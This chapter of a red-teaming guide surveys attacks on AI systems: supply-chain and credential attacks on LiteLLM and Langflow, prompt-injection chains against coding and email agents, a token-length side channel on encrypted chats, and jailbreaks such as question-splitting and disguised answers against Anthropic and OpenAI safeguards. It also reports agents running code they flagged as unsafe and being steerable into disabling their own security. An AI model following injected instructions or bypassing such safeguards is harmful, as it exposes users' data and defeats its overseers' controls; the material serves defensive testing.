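LiteLLM is a gateway that lets one program use models from many companies, so it often holds the keys to all of them. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in its key-checking code only days after the flaw became public. It was an SQL injection flaw, a kind programmers have known how to prevent for decades. NIST records it as being on CISA's list of exploited flaws. A second LiteLLM flaw followed in June, but *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (Help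 Net Security) gave no details of how attackers were using it. CISA added more flaws in early September, and *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) named LiteLLM again, along with Kestra and Starlette.

CISA's list is good evidence that attackers exploit AI infrastructure, but we can't use it to tell whether they do this more often than they attack models. The list only includes flaws with a CVE number, which ordinary software flaws routinely get and new jailbreaks almost never do.

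#### Poisoned suppliers

In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and published a malicious version of it. This probably led to malicious copies of LiteLLM appearing on the main public site for Python packages. The security firm Wiz finds LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group used its access to plant software that stole cloud keys and other credentials from the machines where developers build their programs. It made money from these credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion gangs.

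Attackers have also exploited the extensions and settings of AI agents. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal reported on malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent that could run code on the user's computer. Suspected North Korean hackers later changed the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so that starting the tool downloaded a backdoor. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that they used this against cryptocurrency platforms in the US and Europe. Neither method required deceiving a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports Google's view that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools contributed to several large supply-chain compromises in 2025 and early 2026.

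#### Stolen access

Attackers steal access to good AI models because it is valuable. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* describes "LLMjacking", in which thieves take over AI accounts or cloud computers to use expensive models without paying, and some resell the access. Google's investigators consider the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for criminals who want to use AI, which helps explain the demand for stolen access.

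Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server on which attackers had organised more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. In a separate case, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used it to run a group of AI agents that scanned other systems for vulnerabilities and collected credentials. The attacker planned, built and carried out the campaign in less than six hours, and compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

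#### What Google's investigators concluded

Google Threat Intelligence Group comes closest to testing the claim directly. In February 2026, it reported that during 2025 it saw no direct attacks on frontier models from the state-backed hackers and propaganda groups it tracks. In May it added that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing frontier models' core security, and were using traditional supply-chain tactics instead. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said in November that attackers were mostly still targeting known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at much greater scale.

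This is useful testimony from people who investigate real break-ins. But Google also sells a frontier model, and its team mainly sees misuse of that model and the incidents that clients ask it to investigate. It would not know about every successful attack on other companies' chatbots. Many ordinary jailbreaks could also succeed without counting as a "breakthrough".

Researchers devised EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and MemGhost, so these attacks aren't evidence of what criminals do. The same is true of the attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which used gradients against a malware detector in commercial use. According to the paper, a real adversary might instead change files at random and keep whatever worked best.

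### Attacks that do go through the model

Some goals are hard to reach without attacking the model directly. A competitor who wants to copy a model can ask it a huge number of questions and train a new model on the answers, a method called distillation. In its February report, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make its Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. A later campaign used more than 100 million prompts, spread across thousands of stolen credentials and fraudulent accounts, according to ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*. Google attributed the attempts it saw in 2025 to private companies and researchers, so these groups may still have attacked the model often even though Google found that state-backed hackers made no direct attacks.

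Attackers can sometimes steal the model's files instead. ITmedia also describes a break-in at a healthcare organisation, where the attackers took drug research and a proprietary AI model and then demanded a ransom. But a thief who can't get into a developer's network may have to rely on querying the model.

Someone who wants forbidden help from a model needs either a jailbreak or a model without safeguards. Hackers that Google tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and then asked for help finding flaws in routers. Other attempts failed, including one by a China-based group that used Gemini several days a week. The group set off Gemini's safety systems, and the model refused to build the tools it wanted. Underground services also sell this kind of access. One of them, Xanthorox, claims to have its own model but relies on jailbroken commercial ones.

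Hijacking a user's agent is only sometimes worth an attacker's effort. An attacker who already has the user's password can read the mail without the agent. Prompt injection becomes attractive when the login is well protected, or when the attacker wants to reach thousands of people at once.

#### Simple prompts

The claim compares infrastructure attacks with newly invented attacks, and leaves out simple attacks on models that are hardly new, such as persona jailbreaks like UNC2814's. These may be very common.

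Some attacks combine a simple prompt with a software flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in Langflow user run another user's workflow by supplying its ID. The security firm Sysdig watched an attacker use the flaw to send another user's workflow a plain request for API keys. Most of the attacker's effort went into a different Langflow flaw, which gave them control of the server. Sysdig's researchers described the workflow attack as an afterthought that took two requests, and attackers can be expected to add an attack that takes so little extra effort.

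TeamPCP similarly put extreme text in the code comments of its DUSTMAKER malware, apparently to trigger an AI security scanner's safety measures and make it stop analysing the file. The 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting instructions in AI assistants' memories were also attacking models for gain, with an equally simple method. A red team would miss these attacks if it took the infrastructure-first claim to mean that attacks on models are rare.

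#### Attacks that leave no record

Model attacks are probably also underreported. A server break-in leaves malware, logs or a ransom note, and the victim often calls in investigators, whereas talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer leaves only a conversation that the developer may never read. An attack like ShadowLeak could also go undetected by the victim's own security software. The lack of recorded criminal cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare for models than for servers.

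#### AI and the cost of invention

AI may change which attacks are worth developing by making new ones take less work to invent. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with AI, the first such case it had seen. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. Google inferred that AI was involved partly from the style of the code, which included a made-up severity score. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many targets at once, so the work of finding one flaw could have served many attacks. Google's discovery may have stopped them. The exploit targeted ordinary software, but the same reasoning applies to attacks on AI models.

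AI also makes known flaws easier to exploit. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the model DeepSeek to run attacks. When an attempt on a Langflow flaw failed, the AI agent researched other vulnerabilities that might work. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, partly by hand. Investigators thought the attacker let DeepSeek narrow the list of targets to save computing costs. By November, attackers' agents could compare a program before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update had fixed, and write an exploit to use against anyone who hadn't installed it.

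The result is hard to predict. Using the invented numbers, if AI cuts the cost of the new prompt injection from $60,000 to $6,000, the injection earns $2,000, more than the stolen login's $1,800. But if AI also raises the login's chance of success from 10% to 12%, the login earns $2,200 and is again more profitable. So far, most of attackers' recorded use of AI has been for research, coding and attacks on ordinary software. Tools that automatically discover attacks on models could change which attack earns more.

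On current evidence, the claim is a reasonable guide to where to start. In the recorded break-ins at organisations that build or run AI, attackers mostly used published flaws, poisoned packages and stolen credentials. None of the cases above involved a new machine-learning attack. But nobody has counted all attacks, so we don't know how much more often attackers choose infrastructure. The claim is also no reason to neglect simple prompt attacks.

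### Setting priorities from the harm backwards

A red team can estimate which attacks are worthwhile to an attacker without knowing the exact numbers. It starts with a harm and works backward to find where testing is most useful.

1. **Name the harm.** The team should say what would happen and who would suffer. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend considering both what the system can do and where people use it, since the same model might help a novelist or summarise patients' records. A system's limits also rule out some tests. A small model that can't read a particular encoding won't follow instructions hidden in it.
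2. **List the paths to it.** The list should cover the accounts, software and suppliers as well as the model, its tools and its memory. For every path that goes through the model, it's worth asking whether a stolen password would do the same job.
3. **Rank the paths by cost to the attacker.** A path is cheap if somebody has published the method, if the attacker needs no special access, or if a failed attempt costs nothing. Where two paths cost about the same, the one more likely to succeed comes first.
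4. **Keep some time for severe but unlikely paths.** Attackers choose by what they gain, which may be much less than what the victim loses. A stranger gains nothing when an agent sends the user's resignation to the chief executive, but the user may lose a job. Cost estimates can also be wrong, or go out of date when somebody publishes a new tool.

For the email assistant, suppose the harm is a stranger getting the contents of the user's mailbox. The table lists the paths to that harm, from least to most effort for the attacker. The order is a judgement, and another company might reasonably change it.

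| Path | What the attacker needs | Similar use by real attackers | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompt injection | To send an email | Simple prompts in Langflow and DUSTMAKER | Send known injections, many times each |
| Stolen login or access key | To buy or find a credential | Thousands of stolen secrets on one server | Look for exposed keys, and check how quickly the owner can cancel them |
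| Known software flaw | An unpatched server | Langflow and LiteLLM | Compare installed versions with CISA's list and recent advisories |
| Poisoned package | Control of a supplier's release | LiteLLM | Check which outside code can read the mailbox credentials |
| New prompt injection | Weeks of skilled work | None in the cases above | Develop an attack against the current safeguards |

The easiest way to attack this product is through the model, because anyone can send the assistant an email. The infrastructure-first claim is therefore a poor guide to the first hour of testing, but a better guide to the rest of the week, because the infrastructure has many more places to check. With ten days, a team might spend one on published injections, five on credentials, known flaws and packages, and two on developing a new injection.

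The last two days could go to a severe attack path that no attacker may ever try. For example, an email might make the assistant forward it to everyone in the user's address book. If the recipients had the same assistant, the attack could spread by itself. An attacker who only wanted one mailbox would have little reason to build this, but it could harm very many people.

The order in which to test for attacks depends on the harm. Suppose the assistant remembers suppliers' payment details, and the harm is a payment to a criminal's account. An attacker with the user's password could send false instructions but would have to wait for a suitable invoice. An attacker using a prompt injection could store a false account number in the assistant's memory, where it would stay until the next payment, so the team should test the memory early.

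Starting from the harm can also reveal a fix that blocks several paths to it. If a person has to confirm every new account number by phoning the supplier, neither the stolen password nor the false memory is enough to redirect a payment. The check would also stop some attacks that the team hadn't thought of. There is no equivalent check for the stolen mailbox, because the attacker has succeeded as soon as the mail leaves.

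The team should redo the ranking after each important fix. In the invented example, better login security cut the attacker's return on a stolen login from $1,800 to nothing. The published injection, at $395, then became the most profitable of the three paths, so the team would have good reason to test the injections again.

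## Searching the infrastructure and joining software flaws to model flaws

After a team ranks the paths to a harm, most of the places it has to check are in the infrastructure. It can search them in roughly the order an engineer would use for any networked product. The last step, which is specific to AI, is to assume that an attacker controls the model and work out what the attacker could then reach.

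| Step | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| List components and permissions | Accounts with more rights than they need | Parts the team can't see, such as a supplier's servers |
| Mark where untrusted data enters | Routes from a stranger to the model | Whether anything along the route is broken |
| Check dependencies for known flaws | N-days | Zero-days, and mistakes in the company's own code |
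| Review code and send malformed inputs | Crashes and missing checks | Features that work as designed but help an attacker |
| Check isolation between customers | Shared files, servers and credentials | What an agent can do with its own customer's data |
| Assume the model is hijacked | The damage an attacker could do through it | How often a hijacking would succeed |

### Listing the parts and marking untrusted data

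A useful list shows which account each component runs under, what that account may do, and who can change the component. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee as head of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (the software built around it), the environment where the agent runs, and the outside tools it can call. He notes that the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while engineers can put firm limits on the environment and tools. Permission errors in the environment and tools are therefore the ones a team has the best chance of fixing completely.

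The team then marks every point where text or files from outsiders come in. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from one of two tests that their group at IBM carried out in 2025. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a particular system. The target was a proprietary assistant for GitHub, a site where developers share code. The assistant read bug reports and proposed repairs.

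Anyone who could file a bug report could write text for the model to read, but the assistant only started when the owner of the code tagged the report. Its developers treated the tag as consent to everything the assistant then did. GitHub shows people a formatted version of each report, but the assistant read the raw text. The testers hid instructions in formatting that the displayed page leaves out, so an owner could tag a report without seeing what it told the assistant to do.

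The assistant also relied too heavily on the reports. When a fabricated error message didn't match the code, the assistant often went by the message, and the testers could get it to change its own copy of the code to fit, which could distort the repair it proposed. The assistant posted a detailed reply when an injection failed, so an attacker could practise on their own project before trying a valuable one.

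### Known flaws in borrowed software

Checking dependencies is the quickest step, because a scanner can compare a list of installed versions with public records of known flaws in minutes. The outdated FFmpeg library that Bullwinkel and colleagues found in Microsoft's video service is a typical result. It was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets the server to send requests that the outsider couldn't send directly.

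Updating FFmpeg removed only that known flaw. Microsoft also isolated the component, which limits what an attacker can do with future flaws that a version check can't find in advance.

A scanner also reports flaws that don't matter, since a product may include a vulnerable library without using the vulnerable part. The list from the previous step helps prioritize the findings, because a flaw in software that opens strangers' files deserves attention before the same flaw in software that opens only the company's own files.

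### Reviewing code and sending malformed inputs

Public records don't cover code the company wrote itself, so the team has to read that code and test it. One common test is fuzzing, which means sending a program many malformed inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing works well on software that reads complicated files, but it is much less helpful when the code correctly implements a flawed design.

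The GitHub assistant had this second problem. It could run only approved commands on its server. The developers based the approved list on the commands it often used in benchmark tests, left out obviously dangerous ones, and banned some options of the rest. Eykholt and colleagues found approved commands with lesser-known options that could run any other command. In one case, the developers had banned one option but not a closely related one. These flaws don't make a program crash, so a fuzzer wouldn't report them unless someone specified which outcomes were forbidden. A reviewer who knew the commands well could find them by reading the list.

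The testers used this weakness to open a connection from the assistant's server to one outside the company, which gave them control of the assistant's container, a partly separated environment for running a program. The container could reach cloud storage that held copies of other subscribers' code. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The company had given the testers its source code and a diagram of the system, but the testers think a determined attacker could have worked out much the same information from outside.

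Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating everything an agent runs as untrusted. Its code should run under an account with few permissions, in a sandbox that can contact only named addresses. They reported their findings to the product's developers but don't say what the developers changed.

### Reading encrypted chats from the size of the replies

A system can leak data even if every component passes review. Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but barely changes its length:

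size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used this to read other people's chats. On the services they tested, each message contained the whole reply so far. If message *i* has size *mᵢ*, the newest token therefore has length

*tᵢ = mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁*

Someone on the same café Wi-Fi, or at the user's internet provider, can record the sizes and recover the length of each token.

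Many sentences fit the same lengths. The researchers give the example "She has a ____ and a ____", where the blanks are a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 of the first and 905 of the second, so nearly 800,000 sentences are possible. To choose between them, the researchers trained one language model to guess a reply's opening sentence from its token lengths, and another to guess each later sentence using the one before it as well. This was easier because chatbots started many replies with the same phrases.

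Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed 29% of replies and inferred the topic of 55%. The second figure is generous because they counted a guess as successful if its meaning was similar enough to the original. One guess passed even though it said that alcohol harms sleep patterns and the reply had said liver function. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol and health, but not which illness worried them. On real traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft, the success rate for opening sentences ranged from about 18% to 53%. When the researchers trained their model on ordinary web text instead of the chatbot's own replies, the rate fell to 5%.

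They proposed three fixes: adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in groups, and sending the whole reply at once. Padding uses more bandwidth, and the other two make the chatbot feel slower.

Grouping tokens did not fully prevent leaks. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used the sizes and timing of encrypted messages to detect only whether a user had asked about a particular topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 wordings, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to tell the two apart. The attack worked to some degree on every model. Those from Google and Amazon leaked less, possibly because they sent tokens in larger groups.

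For 17 of the models, McDonald and Bar Or estimate that an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the money-laundering chats without a false alarm, even if only one chat in 10,000 was about that topic. This is a projection, because they asked each target question 100 times and nearly half their data was about money laundering. The estimate also covers only one topic, and a government looking for political dissent might find those chats harder to distinguish from others. Padding, grouping and adding dummy messages each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. Several providers have introduced initial countermeasures.

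Neither a scanner nor a fuzzer would have found this leak, because the encryption and the chatbot both worked correctly. To catch it, a team has to mark where data leaves the system as well as where it enters, and ask what someone watching the connection could learn.

### Checking isolation

AI services often run code for many customers on the same machines. A simple test is to open two accounts, leave a marked file in one and look for it from the other.

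IBM's second penetration test found a weakness of this kind in a platform where users built their own chatbots. Users could give a chatbot a Python interpreter or write new tools for it. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside server, the model identified the code as possibly unsafe but still ran it. The tool builder also had a debugging screen that ran a user's code without using the model, so better refusal training would not have helped.

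The container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and it could contact any site on the internet. Its storage kept files after a session ended, so one user might have been able to read another's files. Eykholt and colleagues recommend removing sensitive files from containers, restricting their connections and keeping each user's data separate.

#### A shared server in Google's chatbot service

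Isolation can also fail between one customer's own agents. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build customer-service chatbots. Developers could add Python code to a chatbot's conversations, and Google ran this code in one server environment shared by all the chatbots in the project that used the feature. The code could overwrite the file that controlled how the environment ran all of their code.

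An attacker with permission to edit one chatbot could therefore take over the others in the project. They could read conversations and make a chatbot ask users for their passwords. They could then restore the original settings so the console looked normal, and Google's logs didn't record the overwritten file. The environment could also send data to the internet even if the customer had set up a security perimeter to prevent that.

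The attacker first needed an edit permission, which limits the threat mostly to insiders and people who steal an employee's login. But a company might give that permission freely for an unimportant chatbot without realising that it also exposed the important ones. Customers couldn't inspect the shared environment, so their own list of components would have left it out.

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. A Google spokesperson says in Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) that the company knows of no customer whose data was compromised. The Hacker News (2026) contrasts this flaw, which did not involve the model, with recent attacks that manipulated one. A red team that only wrote prompts would therefore not have found the flaw.

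### What a hijacked agent could reach

In the final step, the team assumes an attacker controls the agent and tries everything the agent's accounts allow. Researchers at two security firms did this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models and agents. Both firms looked at service agents, which are accounts Google creates so its services can work inside a customer's project.

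In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found two ways for a user with few permissions to take over one of these accounts. The first requires permission to update an agent. The attacker adds a tool containing their own code, waits for somebody to use it, and collects the service agent's credentials from the machine. Those credentials give access to every chat session, the agents' memories and the project's stored files.

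The second flaw affects Ray, a library for spreading AI work across many machines. Someone with only a viewing role could click a link in Google's console and get full control of the machine that coordinated the others. From there, they could take credentials that could read and write the project's files and databases. Some of the account's most powerful permissions didn't work, because Google had limited what the credentials could do.

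Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes a similar problem. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious agent that took its service agent's credentials. By default, an attacker with these credentials could read all the files in the customer's storage. The attacker could also download private Google software used to run Vertex AI, which might help in looking for more flaws.

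Some protections limited what the credentials could do. Their settings appeared to allow access to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, but agents also needed a second permission that they didn't get by default. Google also told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the account from altering the software it had downloaded. A team should therefore try each permission instead of just reading the list.

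Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended", and had not promised a fix when they published in January 2026. After Unit 42's report, Google explained the accounts more clearly in its documentation, changed how developers deploy agents, and advised customers to replace the default account with one that has only the rights their agent needs.

Google's first answer is hard to accept for Ray. A customer that gives someone a viewing role doesn't want them to change its data, and here they could. It doesn't matter much to the customer that each part behaved as Google designed it. The advice to use a separate account is good, but it protects only customers who follow it.

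In all three attacks on Vertex AI, the attacker already had some access to the project or could get their own agent deployed there. An outsider who could only send an email would first need a prompt injection that made the agent run code or reveal its credentials. The findings show what an attacker could gain from such an injection.

#### Whether agents have improved since 2025

Eykholt and colleagues also asked whether agents had become more secure since their two tests. They examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, rather than retesting the same products, because companies often copy or adapt projects like it.

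OpenClaw had many of the defences the earlier products lacked, including lists of approved users and tools, and sandboxes for running the tools. But its rules applied at several levels, and users could easily misunderstand which level took priority. The main session ran outside a sandbox by default, with the same rights as the user. The agent could also change its own code, so an injection could in theory switch off the agent's security features.

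This is reasonable evidence that developers now know which defences to build. It can't show whether the two proprietary products improved, and a rushed company might copy OpenClaw's capabilities without its protections.

### AI models that find flaws in software

Searching code for zero-days used to require scarce specialists, but AI models can now do part of the work. *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, from Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking abilities for their developers, collects figures from about the end of 2025.

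| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep | More than 70 vulnerabilities listed |
| Google DeepMind's CodeMender | 72 security fixes accepted by software projects in six months |
| OpenAI's Aardvark | 10 CVE numbers |
| Irregular's evaluation system | 3 zero-days |
| Finalists in a US government contest | 86% of planted flaws found, up from 37% a year earlier |

Irregular found its three flaws by accident. It was testing models' abilities on more realistic code, and the models reported flaws that turned out to be real. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. One of the Soft Serve flaws was a server-side request forgery, the same kind that Microsoft's testers found in the video service. The maintainers have fixed all three.

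Models have improved since then. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He argues that this result continued a trend visible since 2024, when an AI system in the same government contest found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley found 15 zero-days using that spring's models, and that summer Google reported the first 20 found by Big Sleep.

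These counts show that the models find real flaws, but not how quickly the models are improving, because each team searched different software with a different amount of effort. They also don't show how many flaws the models missed. The contest gives a better indication of that because the organisers planted the flaws and knew the total, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

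#### AI software and other software

Almost all the flaws counted in these figures are in general software. Big Sleep's list covers projects such as SQLite, FFmpeg, curl and Redis, which all kinds of programs use. The totals therefore don't show that AI products have many flaws.

Flaws in AI software are a separate group, which includes the Langflow and LiteLLM flaws that criminals have exploited. The Hacker News lists others, including four in The Librarian, an AI personal assistant, that let an attacker reach the company's administrator console and cloud systems. Another arose because the coding tool Cursor trusted certain basic terminal commands. An injected instruction could use these commands to change settings that other programs relied on, so that a harmless command the user approved later would run the attacker's code.

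The two groups overlap for anyone defending an AI system, because the system contains both kinds of software. A new flaw in FFmpeg could expose a video service even if nobody attacks its model. As AI tools find more of these flaws, defenders will have more patches to install.

Checking the results takes time too. When the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a flaw in the Linux kernel in May 2025, he got about 50 false reports for each real one, according to Irregular. If each report takes half an hour to check, that is about 25 hours of work per real flaw. Irregular says newer tools produce fewer false reports but gives no comparable ratio.

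AI tools may help less with finding permission problems. Most of their published successes are in finding mistakes in source code, where a tool can often prove its finding by running an exploit. The Vertex AI problems came from default settings and the way several services worked together. To find them, a model would need to know what the customer meant to allow, and the code doesn't contain that information. None of the figures above measures how well models find problems of this kind.

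Developers have tried to give defenders a head start by offering trusted security teams more capable tools. Meserole cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, but both companies are members of his organisation, so he has an interest in presenting these programmes favourably. A team with access should probably start with the software that reads strangers' files and the code that runs the agent's tools, because an attacker can reach both.

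### The CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, provided the clearest published example of a chain that joins software flaws to a model flaw. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and web browser to do tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) tells the story:

1. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, and the team used it to learn how the system was built. It later attacked the released product.
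2. The team, which had experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, found two new vulnerabilities of the traditional software kind. It used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.
3. CAISI first thought an attacker couldn't use either flaw, because other security measures in the product stood in the way.
4. On further analysis, the team found that it could get past those measures by hijacking the agent. The hijacking also had to defeat several AI-based protections.
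5. The complete chain worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it let an attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.
6. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI doesn't name the two flaws, explain the repair or give the number of attempts behind the 50%. OpenAI is also describing a failure of its own product, and it presents the test as a success for cooperation. The main facts are unflattering to OpenAI, though, which makes them easier to believe.

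A success rate of 50% is high for an attack that an adversary can repeat. If attempts are independent, two give a 75% chance of at least one success, and three give almost 88%.

The speed of the repair suggests that OpenAI fixed the software flaws or changed a setting, since retraining a model and checking the result would normally take longer. If so, it broke the attack chain at the step that was easiest to fix. That was the right choice for its users, but people could still hijack the agent by other means, and a new software flaw might make hijacking it dangerous again.

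### How two teams could each dismiss half of an attack

CAISI nearly dismissed its own finding, although it had both kinds of expert on one team. Two separate teams could do so more easily. The chance that the whole chain works is

P(chain) = P(hijack) × P(software flaws work, given a hijack)

A software team that doesn't study injections may assume they never succeed, so it gives a low priority to flaws that outsiders can't reach directly. A model team knows that hijackings happen but may assume that the product's other protections will limit the damage. Both teams are right about the part they tested, but an attack that combines the two kinds of flaw still works half the time.

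Microsoft's three-step attack would be even easier to overlook. It began with leaked function names and ended with a script that collected private user data. A software team might call the leaked names harmless, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mention no conventional software bug in this chain. OpenAI had two specific flaws to patch, but a product like Microsoft's needs tighter limits on what a model-written script can access.

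Sometimes an attack combines a model flaw with an ordinary software setting. The Hacker News describes an attack on Google's Gemini by the firm Miggo Security. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked Gemini about their schedule, Gemini summarised the user's private meetings in a new calendar event. At many companies, the default settings let the attacker see that event. Google has since fixed the problem. Separate tests of the calendar and Gemini's answer would have found nothing wrong, because the sharing feature worked correctly and the answer was harmless.

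One remedy is for the team to keep findings that seem unexploitable and record why it dismissed each one. It can then check whether those reasons still hold if an attacker controls the model. The table gives three invented examples for the email assistant.

| Software finding | Reason for dismissing it | If an attacker controls the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An internal contacts service needs no login | Outsiders can't connect to it | The assistant can connect to it |
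| A page changes mail settings without confirmation | Only the user can open it | The assistant is logged in as the user |
| An error message reveals file names | The names are useless by themselves | The assistant can open the files |

This also saves work. A company with 20 dismissed software findings and 10 working injections has 200 possible pairs, which is too many to test by hand. Most of the injections will give the attacker the same control over the assistant, so the team can ask the question once for each software finding. It then needs to build a full chain only for the few findings where the answer is yes.

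## Searching the model and its safeguards with human testers

Testers have to find a model's weaknesses by sending it text or images and studying the replies, because models have no equivalent of the public lists of flaws that a team can check for its version of the serving software. Trying clever prompts at random sometimes works, but skilled testers usually start with an idea about why a safeguard would fail.

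### From a hunch to a working attack

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that check users' messages to its model Claude and Claude's replies. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic reports that the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but that two kinds of attack still got through. In one, the attacker breaks a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, which the model reassembles and answers. In the other, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving dangerous chemicals harmless names.

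Anthropic doesn't describe how its testers came up with the disguised answers, but a tester could think of them by reasoning about the design. One classifier checked the question and another checked the answer, so both might miss a meaning that depended on the two together. This reasoning is a better starting point than "try a riddle" because a tester can use it to predict which attacks should work and which should fail.

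The tester then looks for a quick test that could show the idea is wrong. Asking one question a few times is enough to see whether anything gets through. If nothing does, the tester has lost a few minutes and can move on to the next idea.

If a prompt gets through, the tester changes one part of it at a time to see which parts matter. Suppose the prompt combined a code word, a story and a demand for a particular format. If the attack works just as well without the story, the story was unnecessary. Testers who skip this step may report the story as the attack, and the developer may then build a filter against stories.

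A jailbreak that gets an answer to only one question is narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks. These let a user get accurate help throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. To check whether a jailbreak is universal, the tester tries the same method on many other questions without redesigning it.

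The jailbroken model's answers also have to be accurate, because an attacker gains little from incorrect chemistry. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, from 74% to as little as 32%. Other jailbreaks lowered it less, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

The last step is to run the attack on the product that customers use, with its monitoring and account bans switched on. The monitoring may detect a jailbreak that works on the model alone. But if some of the product's traffic never reaches the filters, attacks that the filters would have blocked can succeed.

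Testing the hypothesis properly also helps with the fix. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question, which cut successful jailbreaks by more than half in human testing. If it had only taught the old classifiers a list of code words, attackers could have picked new ones. The combined classifier needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic now screens exchanges with a check that uses less computing power and sends only the suspicious ones to the combined classifier.

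### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025 UK AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat the safeguards OpenAI uses against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The team included specialists in attacking AI and biosecurity specialists, who could judge whether an answer would really help someone do harm.

OpenAI gave the team much more access than a customer gets. The table lists what it provided, with the most likely use of each item.

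| Access | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI hadn't released | Whether a planned defence works while OpenAI can still change it cheaply |
| "Helpful-only" models, with certain guardrails removed | Whether the other safeguards hold if the model stops refusing |
| Internal policy on biological misuse | Whether an answer is a failure or something OpenAI means to allow |
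| The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations | Why a monitor missed one attack and caught another |
| Selected safeguards and account bans switched off | Which layer stopped an attack, and what happens if the tester keeps going |

An ordinary user who gets a refusal can't tell which layer caused it. They might spend days rewording a prompt for the model when a separate classifier is blocking it. UK AISI could test each layer alone and then combine what it learned into an attack on all of them.

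The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, sometimes using a configuration OpenAI had built for that test. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

OpenAI fixed some of the problems by changing the product. UK AISI had found settings that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation, and retraining a classifier wouldn't have helped because it never saw that material. In response to other reports, OpenAI corrected how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers further. It also tested its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found by hand and with automated methods.

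According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to build a universal jailbreak that got past the full moderation system, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI thinks a criminal doing the same would probably lose their account before finishing.

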